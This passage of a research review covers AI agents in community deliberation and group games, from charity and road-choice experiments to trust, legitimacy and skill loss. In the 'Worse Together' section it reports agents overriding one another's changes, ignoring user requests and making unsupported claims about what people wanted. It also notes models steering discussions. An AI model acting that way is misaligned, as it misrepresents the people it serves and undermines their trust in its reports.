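A stricter protocol would count an opinion only after the user had approved it. This would make consent clear, but users would have to spend the time that delegation was supposed to save. A reasonable compromise would be to let agents suggest arguments freely but require the user's approval for votes. Jang and colleagues likewise see more promise in using agents to bring out arguments than to simulate a public.

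Approval still doesn't give people the chance to revise their views, which is the purpose of deliberation. An agent that had interviewed the Japanese citizens before their weekend of discussion would have correctly reported majority support for pension privatisation but missed the later collapse of that support. If the agent instead changed its position during the discussion, it would be guessing how its user would respond to arguments the user had never heard. The Korean experiments suggest that such a guess may reflect the model more than the person. If so, the model would be steering the discussion, even if every agent had started with an accurate account of its user's views.

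Users might still learn something from what their agents do. In the study of pluralistic agents, people's own budgets moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 points when they took part themselves. This suggests that people can still reconsider their views when they delegate. But the study had no group that answered twice without any deliberation in between, so some of the movement may be inconsistency. Its participants were also paid to pay attention, while most people with an agent on a platform like Habermolt would be doing something else.

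After a deliberation, an agent could show its user the best argument against their position, with a link to the person who made it, and ask whether they still held the same view. This would take the user a few minutes instead of an evening, and any change of mind would be their own. Neither Habermolt nor the pluralistic agents study has tested this.

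## Do groups that include AI agents coordinate better than people alone?

There is no correct way to split money among charities, so in the charity experiments researchers could measure whether groups agreed but not whether they succeeded. In other experiments, people play games for real money, and researchers can score how well the group does. Some games test cooperation, where each person gains by leaving the effort to the rest of the group. Other games test coordination, where everyone wants the same result but has trouble arranging it.

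### The public goods game

The standard test of cooperation is the public goods game. In the version that Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, each of four players can put coins into a shared fund, which the organiser multiplies by 1.6. Suppose each player has ten coins, and the organiser divides the fund equally. If players contribute either everything or nothing, they end up with:

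| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Everyone else ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 16 | – |
| Three | 12 | 22 |
| Two | 8 | 18 |
| One | 4 | 14 |
| None | – | 10 |

Each coin in the fund earns 0.4 for every player, including the one who gave it. Giving a coin therefore costs the giver 0.6 but makes the group 0.6 richer. Whatever the others do, a player ends up six coins better off by contributing nothing than by contributing all ten coins, yet if all four contribute nothing, each gets ten coins instead of 16. Residents of a town face a similar problem when they would all benefit from a flood barrier but would prefer their neighbours to pay for it. When Koster and colleagues divided the fund equally, contributions fell over the ten rounds.

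### Four experiments without language models

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers tried several ways of using AI to help people in such games. None of these systems was a language model.

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) put 4,000 people into networks with 20 positions each. Each person chose one of three colours and could see only their direct neighbours' choices. Each group had five minutes to choose colours so that no two neighbours matched, and earned more for finishing sooner.

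Groups can get stuck in this game even when everyone plays sensibly. Suppose four people in a row have only two colours to choose from and have picked green, orange, orange, green. The two in the middle clash, but if either switches, they will clash with their other neighbour instead. If the second person switches to green anyway, which looks like a mistake, the first can switch to orange, and the row becomes orange, green, orange, green, with no clashes.

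In some networks, the researchers replaced three people with bots that usually avoided clashes but sometimes picked a colour at random. When the bots held the best-connected positions and picked at random 10 per cent of the time, the median time to solve the game fell from 232 seconds to 103. Groups with these bots solved 17 of 20 games, compared with 20 of 30 for people alone. The bots also changed how people played with one another, which reduced clashes elsewhere in the network.

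This was the only one of nine combinations of randomness and position that significantly helped, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Players were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots were more random, so an organiser who judged the bots by asking participants about them might have removed the ones that worked.

*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) introduced S#, a learning algorithm for playing repeated two-player games with people. One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. S# and its human partners seldom cooperated until the researchers let players send messages from a fixed list before each round. The messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between S# and people and between two people.

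Two copies of S# cooperated more reliably than two people did, because S# usually kept its promises and did not abandon an arrangement that was working. Crandall and colleagues estimate that people would have done nearly as well if they had done the same. However, these were two-player games, where each player can easily see whether the other has kept a promise, which is much harder in a town of thousands.

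Koster and colleagues used AI to redesign how the shared fund is divided in a public goods game. In each round, one player received ten coins and the other three all received the same amount, between two and ten. The researchers trained an AI to divide the fund in the way that would win the most votes from simulated players, which imitated how real people had played. Real people then tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which to use in the final rounds.

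Suppose a player with ten coins contributes two, and three players with four coins each contribute everything. The fund grows from 14 coins to 22.4, and the rival rules divide it as follows:

| Rival rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets | Votes for the AI's rule against this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5.6 | 5.6 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins given | 3.2 | 6.4 | 60.8% |
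| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins given | 1.4 | 7.0 | 54.5% |

The votes come from games with various starting amounts, and the AI's rule had no reliable advantage over the third rival when those amounts were most unequal. The AI's rule resembled that rival but paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of their coins. It also won 63.3 per cent of votes against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote.

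Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a rule chosen by majority vote could exploit a minority. The richer player in this game had some protection, because they could stop contributing. When the researchers trained another AI on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, its rule favoured the three poorer players so heavily that the richer one did stop, and everyone lost. But the 20 residents who need a lift to the pharmacy have no shared fund to stop paying into, so a rule that ignored them might not hurt the majority.

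**Recommended partners.** McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, tested an AI planner in groups of 16 people. In each of 15 rounds, players chose whether to pay a small amount for each of their neighbours, who would each receive twice that amount. The planner then recommended which connections to make or break, and players could refuse. On average, 69.5 per cent of players cooperated at the start. By the last round, the rates were:

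| Recommendations | Players cooperating |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8% |
| Random | 57.0% |
| Keep cooperators away from the rest | 61.2% |
| AI planner | 77.7% |

The planner moved people who refused to cooperate into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, rather than isolating them, and many began to cooperate. Money does not fully explain the change, because those who kept refusing still earned more on average.

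The researchers then wrote the planner's strategy as a simple rule based on the round number and players' latest choices. For example, the rule recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a non-cooperator 4.8 per cent of the time in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last. The rule worked about as well as the original planner. This matters for communities because members can read and argue about a short rule but not a neural network.

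### What happens when language models join the group?

Newer experiments with language models are less encouraging. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of 20 to choose between two roads every day for 40 days. Each road took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of players using it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute journey. Each day, players received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, with a warning that many others were expected to switch to it.

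The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini. Average journeys, in minutes, were:

| Agents among the 20 players | Whole group | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | 61.8 | – |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |
| 20 | 96 | – | 96 |

Adding agents gave no clear benefit at any number tested, and adding 15 made the group slower. Nearly all the agents predicted that others would follow the tip, so they crowded onto the other road and stayed there. People had more varied habits, which kept the all-human groups close to an even split between the roads. In the mixed groups, people gradually learned to take the road that the agents avoided.

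If those agents had been travelling on behalf of residents, people who delegated would have spent almost 37 minutes longer on the road than people who chose for themselves, and the group average alone would not show this difference.

The size of the problem depends on the model and its settings. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before answering, all-agent groups averaged 70 to 75 minutes. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at its default settings even without the warning, so newer models will not necessarily fix the problem. The prompts also told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to overthink the tip.

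*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a similar failure without any people. Nine agents each had a job to complete and chose between two options, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. When agents running on one of the models learned of an earlier success, all nine chose the larger option in each of 24 runs, so they completed six jobs instead of a possible eight. The researchers also tested giving each agent a private random number and sending those with a number below 0.22 to the smaller option, which would send two of the nine there on average. Like the bots in the colour game, agents that are too alike may need some randomness.

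The effect of adding agents may also not grow steadily with their number. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied groups whose members repeatedly described things to one another, and found that they passed through three distinct patterns as the share of agents grew. In the road game, five or ten agents barely changed the group's average, but 15 changed it a lot. A successful trial with a few agents may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when most residents have one.

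### Does cooperation fall when people know a player is an AI?

Telling people that a partner is an AI seems to have little effect in group games where they see only the total contributions. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people played a public goods game with partners labelled human or AI. Contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and fell to around 30 to 40 over ten rounds under both labels. Groups with partners labelled human gave only a few tokens more. Shirado and Christakis likewise found that their bots helped just as much in an additional experiment where 340 people knew about them.

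How an agent behaves may affect cooperation more than whether it is labelled as an AI. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, a pattern researchers call the machine penalty. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,152 people took part with selfish, cooperative or fair language-model agents. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners, even though they sometimes broke their promises. People may take advantage of a partner that always cooperates, but the fair agents established cooperation as the norm.

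However, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) reports that people can respond badly when language models make decisions in games of trust, fairness and cooperation. This is a particular concern for AI representatives, because a resident might be less generous towards a neighbour who sent an agent.

Overall, the group experiments give organisers little reason to hide AI players. But telling people that "some players are AI" may not be enough. Participants in the road game knew this, yet their average guess of the share of AI players was between 63 and 69 per cent whether the true share was 25, 50 or 75 per cent. An organiser should probably say how many players are AI and whom each one acts for.

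### Should everyone have their own agent?

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own. They tested five models in 77 scenarios where users had to share something limited. The group did worse with separate agents in all four settings, even when the agents could message one another. Claude Opus 5 achieved the following results, where 100 per cent is the best possible:

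| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing machines that test their code before a release | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients seeking appointments at a full clinic | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent met the request about twice as often as the teams.

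The teams failed for different reasons. In the computing task, a smaller share of agents did anything as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents acted in teams of four and 10 per cent in teams of 16. In the group bookings, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that completed the order, but that agent often placed the order before reading the request. Agents also overrode one another's changes and made unsupported claims about what people wanted.

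More communication did not always help. Opus 5 teams did better at the clinic when agents couldn't message one another directly but could still read shared patient notes (81 per cent against 70 per cent in the runs that could be compared).

Better procedures fixed much of the problem. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams' score to 95 per cent, above the single agent's original score. For group bookings, the researchers reran cases that had failed. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 46 per cent of reruns with no changes, and in 73 per cent when they were stopped from completing an order until they had read all their messages.

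These results are a warning for platforms such as Habermolt, where every user has an agent. They do not show that a town should put one AI in charge, because no people took part and the researchers decided how much each job was worth. Residents might want separate agents because they disagree about whose needs are most urgent, and a single agent's misjudgment of this would affect everyone. As a compromise, separate agents could argue for their users while a shared procedure that residents had approved beforehand allocated the resource.

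### Do people and AI do better together than apart?

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). This meta-analysis combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Its measure is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores, expressed in standard deviations.

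People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The result depended on who was stronger to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

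In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human-AI combinations may perform worse relative to AI alone as AI improves, because people will more often overrule a system that is right.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). They seemed to do better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but this gain was not statistically significant. The difference between the two types of task was significant, which gives some support to letting AI help draft proposals.

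People in the experiments behind the meta-analysis may not have had a fair chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined its 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned whether their answers were right. When people received both this feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30, an uncertain estimate). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). No experiment randomly varied whether people received feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

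Communities often can't get this kind of feedback on questions such as whether to close the high street. Community Notes is a better candidate, because fact-checkers could tell raters which notes were accurate.

For most community decisions, the comparison with people alone is also more relevant than the comparison with AI alone, because an AI that decided without residents would lack their authority, however well it scored. The finding that AI might do better alone therefore does not justify leaving residents out. It is a better reason to give AI full responsibility for narrow jobs with checkable answers, such as finding duplicate comments. Only three of the experiments tested dividing a task this way, and their results were inconclusive.

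### How far do these results apply to real communities?

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes that much of what researchers know about cooperation between people and AI comes from one person dealing with one machine. The group games are closer to community life, but they still involve small numbers of strangers who play briefly and never meet again. Real neighbours have reputations, friendships and sometimes grudges, which could make cooperation easier or harder than in a game, so the game results don't show that a planner would raise volunteering in a town from 43 to 78 per cent.

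The problem of similar agents making the same choice seems more likely to carry over, because it doesn't depend on how people feel about one another. If hundreds of residents used the same model to book electric car chargers, their agents could all pick the same quiet hour. The redistribution experiment is harder to apply because taxpayers, unlike the players, can't try two systems within half an hour and see exactly what everyone received before voting.

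The biggest difference is that a game comes with an agreed score. Everyone in the road game wanted a shorter journey, and everyone in the colour game wanted to finish quickly. The dispute over the high street is largely about how to weigh a calmer street against access to the pharmacy. The results from games are therefore more useful to a community that has settled its aims and needs to carry them out.

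A town could test this with the car chargers. In randomly chosen weeks, residents' own agents would book the chargers, and in the other weeks a single scheduler would book them under rules that residents had approved. The town could then compare average waiting times, and check separately how long people without an agent waited.

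## Do people accept decisions that AI helped to make?

Many members of a community could refuse to accept a decision that AI helped to make, even if it is a good one. Losers' consent, the acceptance of a decision by the people who opposed it, matters because the decision binds them too. For example, if a council closes the high street to cars, residents who voted against the closure also have to park somewhere else.

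This consent can weaken when people lose repeatedly. In *The effect of accumulated losses on perceptions of legitimacy*, Kern, Marien and Muradova asked 2,146 people in Ireland to vote in three mock referendums. After each vote, participants were told that they had won or lost, with the result assigned at random. Their acceptance of the decision and their faith in the procedure fell with every loss. Those who lost all three times also thought worse of the political system as a whole. Although the procedure was the same for everyone, repeated losers were more likely to consider it unfair.

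A better procedure may not make people much more willing to accept a decision. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports a series of experiments in Sweden. In some, the researchers gave school classes about $290 each and varied how the class decided whether to donate the money or spend it on a celebration. Students' acceptance depended far more on whether they got the outcome they wanted than on how the decision was made. Even a fair AI tool therefore probably won't reconcile many people to a result they dislike.

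### Would people take part in the first place?

*Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how 1,850 adults in Germany react to the idea of AI in deliberation. They read descriptions of six tasks in an online discussion, such as choosing participants, summarising contributions or checking facts. Three of the tasks, chosen at random, were given to AI and the other three to people. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and what quality they expected.

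| Share above the midpoint of the scale | Human does the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expect good deliberation | 56.9% | 47.5% |

If people acted on these answers, an organiser who announced an AI facilitator would lose about 16 per cent of potential participants. Among 761 people who showed little or no interest in at least one AI format, 45 per cent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with people. Respondents were especially wary of using AI to summarise or organise arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising use. They rated AI fact-checking about as highly as human fact-checking.

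The effect depended heavily on what people thought of AI. On average, AI reduced willingness by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, and the reduction grew by 0.13 for each extra point of concern about AI's risks. It would be 0.56 points for someone two points more worried than average and 0.04 for someone two points less worried. The effect was smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI, used it more or thought it could have human qualities. Attitudes to technology in general did not change the effect.

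Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide" between people who are comfortable with AI and people who are not. A citizens' assembly could match the population on age, income and education and still contain too few AI sceptics, which would be a particular problem if its subject were AI. Organisers who choose members by lottery could reduce the imbalance by asking volunteers about their attitude to AI and balancing the group on that as well.

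### Why are people who have used these systems more positive?

People who take part in AI-run deliberation tend to like it. Tessler and colleagues report that users of the Habermas Machine usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. More than 30,000 people had used Stanford's automated moderator by the end of 2025. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that participants were about as satisfied as people who had deliberated in person on a comparable topic.

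Several things could explain the gap:

- The Germans were imagining a system they had never tried, and experience may have reassured them.
- People who strongly dislike AI may never have joined the other studies, or may have joined only because they were paid.
- The German descriptions included AI that chooses participants and combines their opinions. Stanford's moderator mostly manages the speaking queue, which gives people less to object to.
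- Each German respondent read about both human and AI moderators, which may have drawn attention to the difference.

These explanations are compatible. The German result is probably the better guide to recruitment, since most people who receive an invitation have never used such a system. But saying no in a survey is easier than turning down a real invitation, especially a paid one. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest testing real invitations. A town could run some groups with an AI facilitator and some with a human one, say which in each invitation letter, and compare how many people accept.

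### Does it help losers to hear from other people?

Fulay and five co-authors tested whether AI could help people accept a decision by letting them hear the experiences behind other people's views. They recruited 181 Americans and randomly divided them into four groups, so that some had an interview, some saw other people's profiles, some did both and some did neither. The full process had four steps:

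1. A voice-based AI interviewed each person for 45 minutes about their life and their views on work. Another model used the transcript to predict their support for three policies, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. These predictions were 82 per cent accurate.
2. About a week later, participants voted on each policy.
3. They saw a map of other interviewees, arranged by predicted support, and opened at least three profiles, one each with low, medium and high support. The profiles included recordings of the person describing relevant experiences. On average, people listened to about six minutes of audio.
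4. They learned the result, which always went against them.

The table shows the effect of seeing the profiles on people who had not been interviewed, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Understanding of how the group reached the decision | 0.77 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | 0.34 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 |
| Actual support for the policy | 0.10 |

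The first two effects are large, the next two are less certain, and the last is indistinguishable from zero. Participants who saw the profiles also considered other people more rational and more worthy of respect, but were not significantly more willing to talk to them. They trusted the process more without changing their minds about the policy, which is roughly what losers' consent requires.

Among people who had given an interview, the estimated gain in trust was only 0.18, perhaps because they had put more into the process and were more disappointed to lose. These people most resemble participants in a real consultation. Those who had neither an interview nor the profiles saw little more than a ballot and a result, so a short written explanation might also have raised their trust. Because everyone lost, the study cannot show whether the profiles helped losers more than winners.

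### Can people trust a process that doesn't deserve it?

The same experiment shows how trust can be misplaced. To make everyone lose, the researchers fixed the results and chose profiles to match them. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it, and opponents saw a crowd that mostly supported it. This was a reasonable way to study losing, but real voices increased people's trust in a result that no vote had produced. One participant correctly suspected that the figures were invented, but was reassured by hearing their own recording.

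People can also become more satisfied without gaining any influence. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied groups in which one member was senior to the others. Minority members were more satisfied when an AI offered counterarguments, but the groups followed the senior member's preference in 80 per cent of cases across all conditions, including the one without AI. Participants in the charity experiments praised the facilitators as inclusive, although the facilitators shifted some donations and did not make participation more equal. In Bowling Green, most surveyed residents expected AI to improve a plan before anyone had written it.

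Trust is useful evidence of a good process only if it falls when the process gets worse. A town could check this by showing some residents an accurate summary of their comments and others a summary that leaves out their request for access to the pharmacy. If both groups trusted their summary equally, a high trust score would be weak evidence that a summary was accurate. The town would need to tell everyone about the test afterwards and base its decision only on the accurate summary.

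### What would make trust deserved?

Disclosure, audit, appeal and a final human decision could each help. Researchers have tested disclosure and final human decisions more than audit and appeal, but they have mostly measured how these affect people's reactions.

**Disclosure** lets people decide whether to take part and how much to rely on what the AI produces, but it doesn't remove the AI's influence. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that introduced arguments into discussions, and found that labelling it as AI made no significant difference to how many distinct arguments people raised. Disclosure can also disadvantage minorities. In the study of groups with a senior member, one version of the AI passed on minority members' views, but the majority discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine.

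These drawbacks do not justify secrecy, since people who don't know about the AI cannot consent to its role. An "AI-assisted" label is not enough. Residents would learn more from a description of what the AI did and a link to the original comments.

**An audit** could find steering that participants cannot see. An independent auditor could read the original comments, examine the model's instructions and rejected drafts, and rerun the process with a different model. Some of Fulay's participants wanted an outside body to vouch for the process. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch list auditability among the features whose effect on public scepticism still needs testing. But an auditor's approval could create undeserved trust if the auditor checked very little or depended on the software company for work.

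**An appeal** gives people a way to correct mistakes that affect them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people need a clear way to challenge a decision, a prompt and impartial review, an explanation, and a remedy. For the high street, residents who need the pharmacy could ask someone outside the organising team to compare the summary with their comments. If the summary had left out their request, the council would have to delay its vote until it was corrected. Publishing the number of successful appeals would show whether the right to appeal had any effect.

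The evidence on appeals is indirect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a Belgian experiment that suggested appeals and more human involvement could improve people's views of government AI. Fulay's system let participants dispute the AI's prediction of their position, but the experiment did not measure that feature's effect separately. Neither study shows whether appeals would correct errors in an AI-assisted deliberation.

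**A final human decision** makes someone answerable for the result. The same review describes a 2020 German experiment in which people considered AI decisions in public administration more legitimate when AI supported human officials than when it replaced them, and consistently saw fully automated decisions as illegitimate. This is good evidence about what people want, but a human decision offers little protection if the official has read only a misleading summary. It would offer more if officials had to read a sample of the original comments and give their own reasons.

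### Could AI weaken people's ability to deliberate?

Even a trustworthy process could leave people less able to manage without it. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, written for DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies. They say assemblies are valuable partly because members practise seven skills: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (which includes sharing feelings and tolerating conflict), collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

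They judge a tool by whether people keep the skill after they stop using it, as people who learn arithmetic on an abacus do. Participants lose almost no practice when AI transcribes and translates. Having it write the first draft of a summary takes away some practice, but may be worthwhile if members then revise the draft themselves. Having it interpret the discussion, or face someone who disagrees in a participant's place, defeats the purpose. Like earlier critics, they doubt that the Habermas Machine produces deliberation at all. They object even more strongly to AI representatives, which leave a person no chance to practise any of the seven skills.

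Chwalisz and colleagues favour a practice from Japan, where an AI tool asks some assembly members, after they hear an expert, what they think and what they do not yet understand. The members discuss their answers at their tables. Chwalisz and colleagues also recommend private prompts that help inexperienced facilitators improve, and public investment in AI that communities can control. One co-author runs Dembrane, a company whose software is among their good examples, so independent tests of these recommendations would be useful.

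The best evidence of skill loss comes from education. In a school trial described in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), about 1,000 students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better during practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that the problem can appear within minutes. In one of its experiments, 201 adults answered reading questions, some with help from GPT-5 on the first five. Those who had help did worse, and gave up more readily, once they had to work alone.

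These findings make the concern plausible, but none of the experiments involved deliberation. A person in a facilitated discussion still has to listen and respond, whereas someone solving a mathematics problem can hand the whole task to a chatbot. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge the evidence is incomplete and call for long-term studies and ways to measure the seven skills. Most people never join an assembly, so an imperfect AI-run discussion might give them more practice than they would otherwise get.

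Researchers also disagree about which tools weaken skills. Chwalisz and colleagues criticise Stanford's moderator for replacing a human facilitator and imposing rigid speaking times. Gelauff and colleagues say that its limited role encourages groups to take charge of their own conversation. Researchers could test these claims by bringing former participants together a few months later, in new groups with no facilitator, and observing how well they include one another and respond to objections. They could then compare the results with those of people who had used a human facilitator.

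Another reason to preserve these skills, according to Chwalisz and colleagues, is that AI companies could raise prices or withdraw access to their models. A community that can still run its own meetings could carry on. Some dependence may be worth accepting, though. In the Luxembourg town of Esch-sur-Alzette, a 40-person assembly deliberated in seven languages, and AI gave each member a summary of the day in their own language, which a facilitator had checked. Without these summaries, some members might have found it much harder to follow what the others had said.
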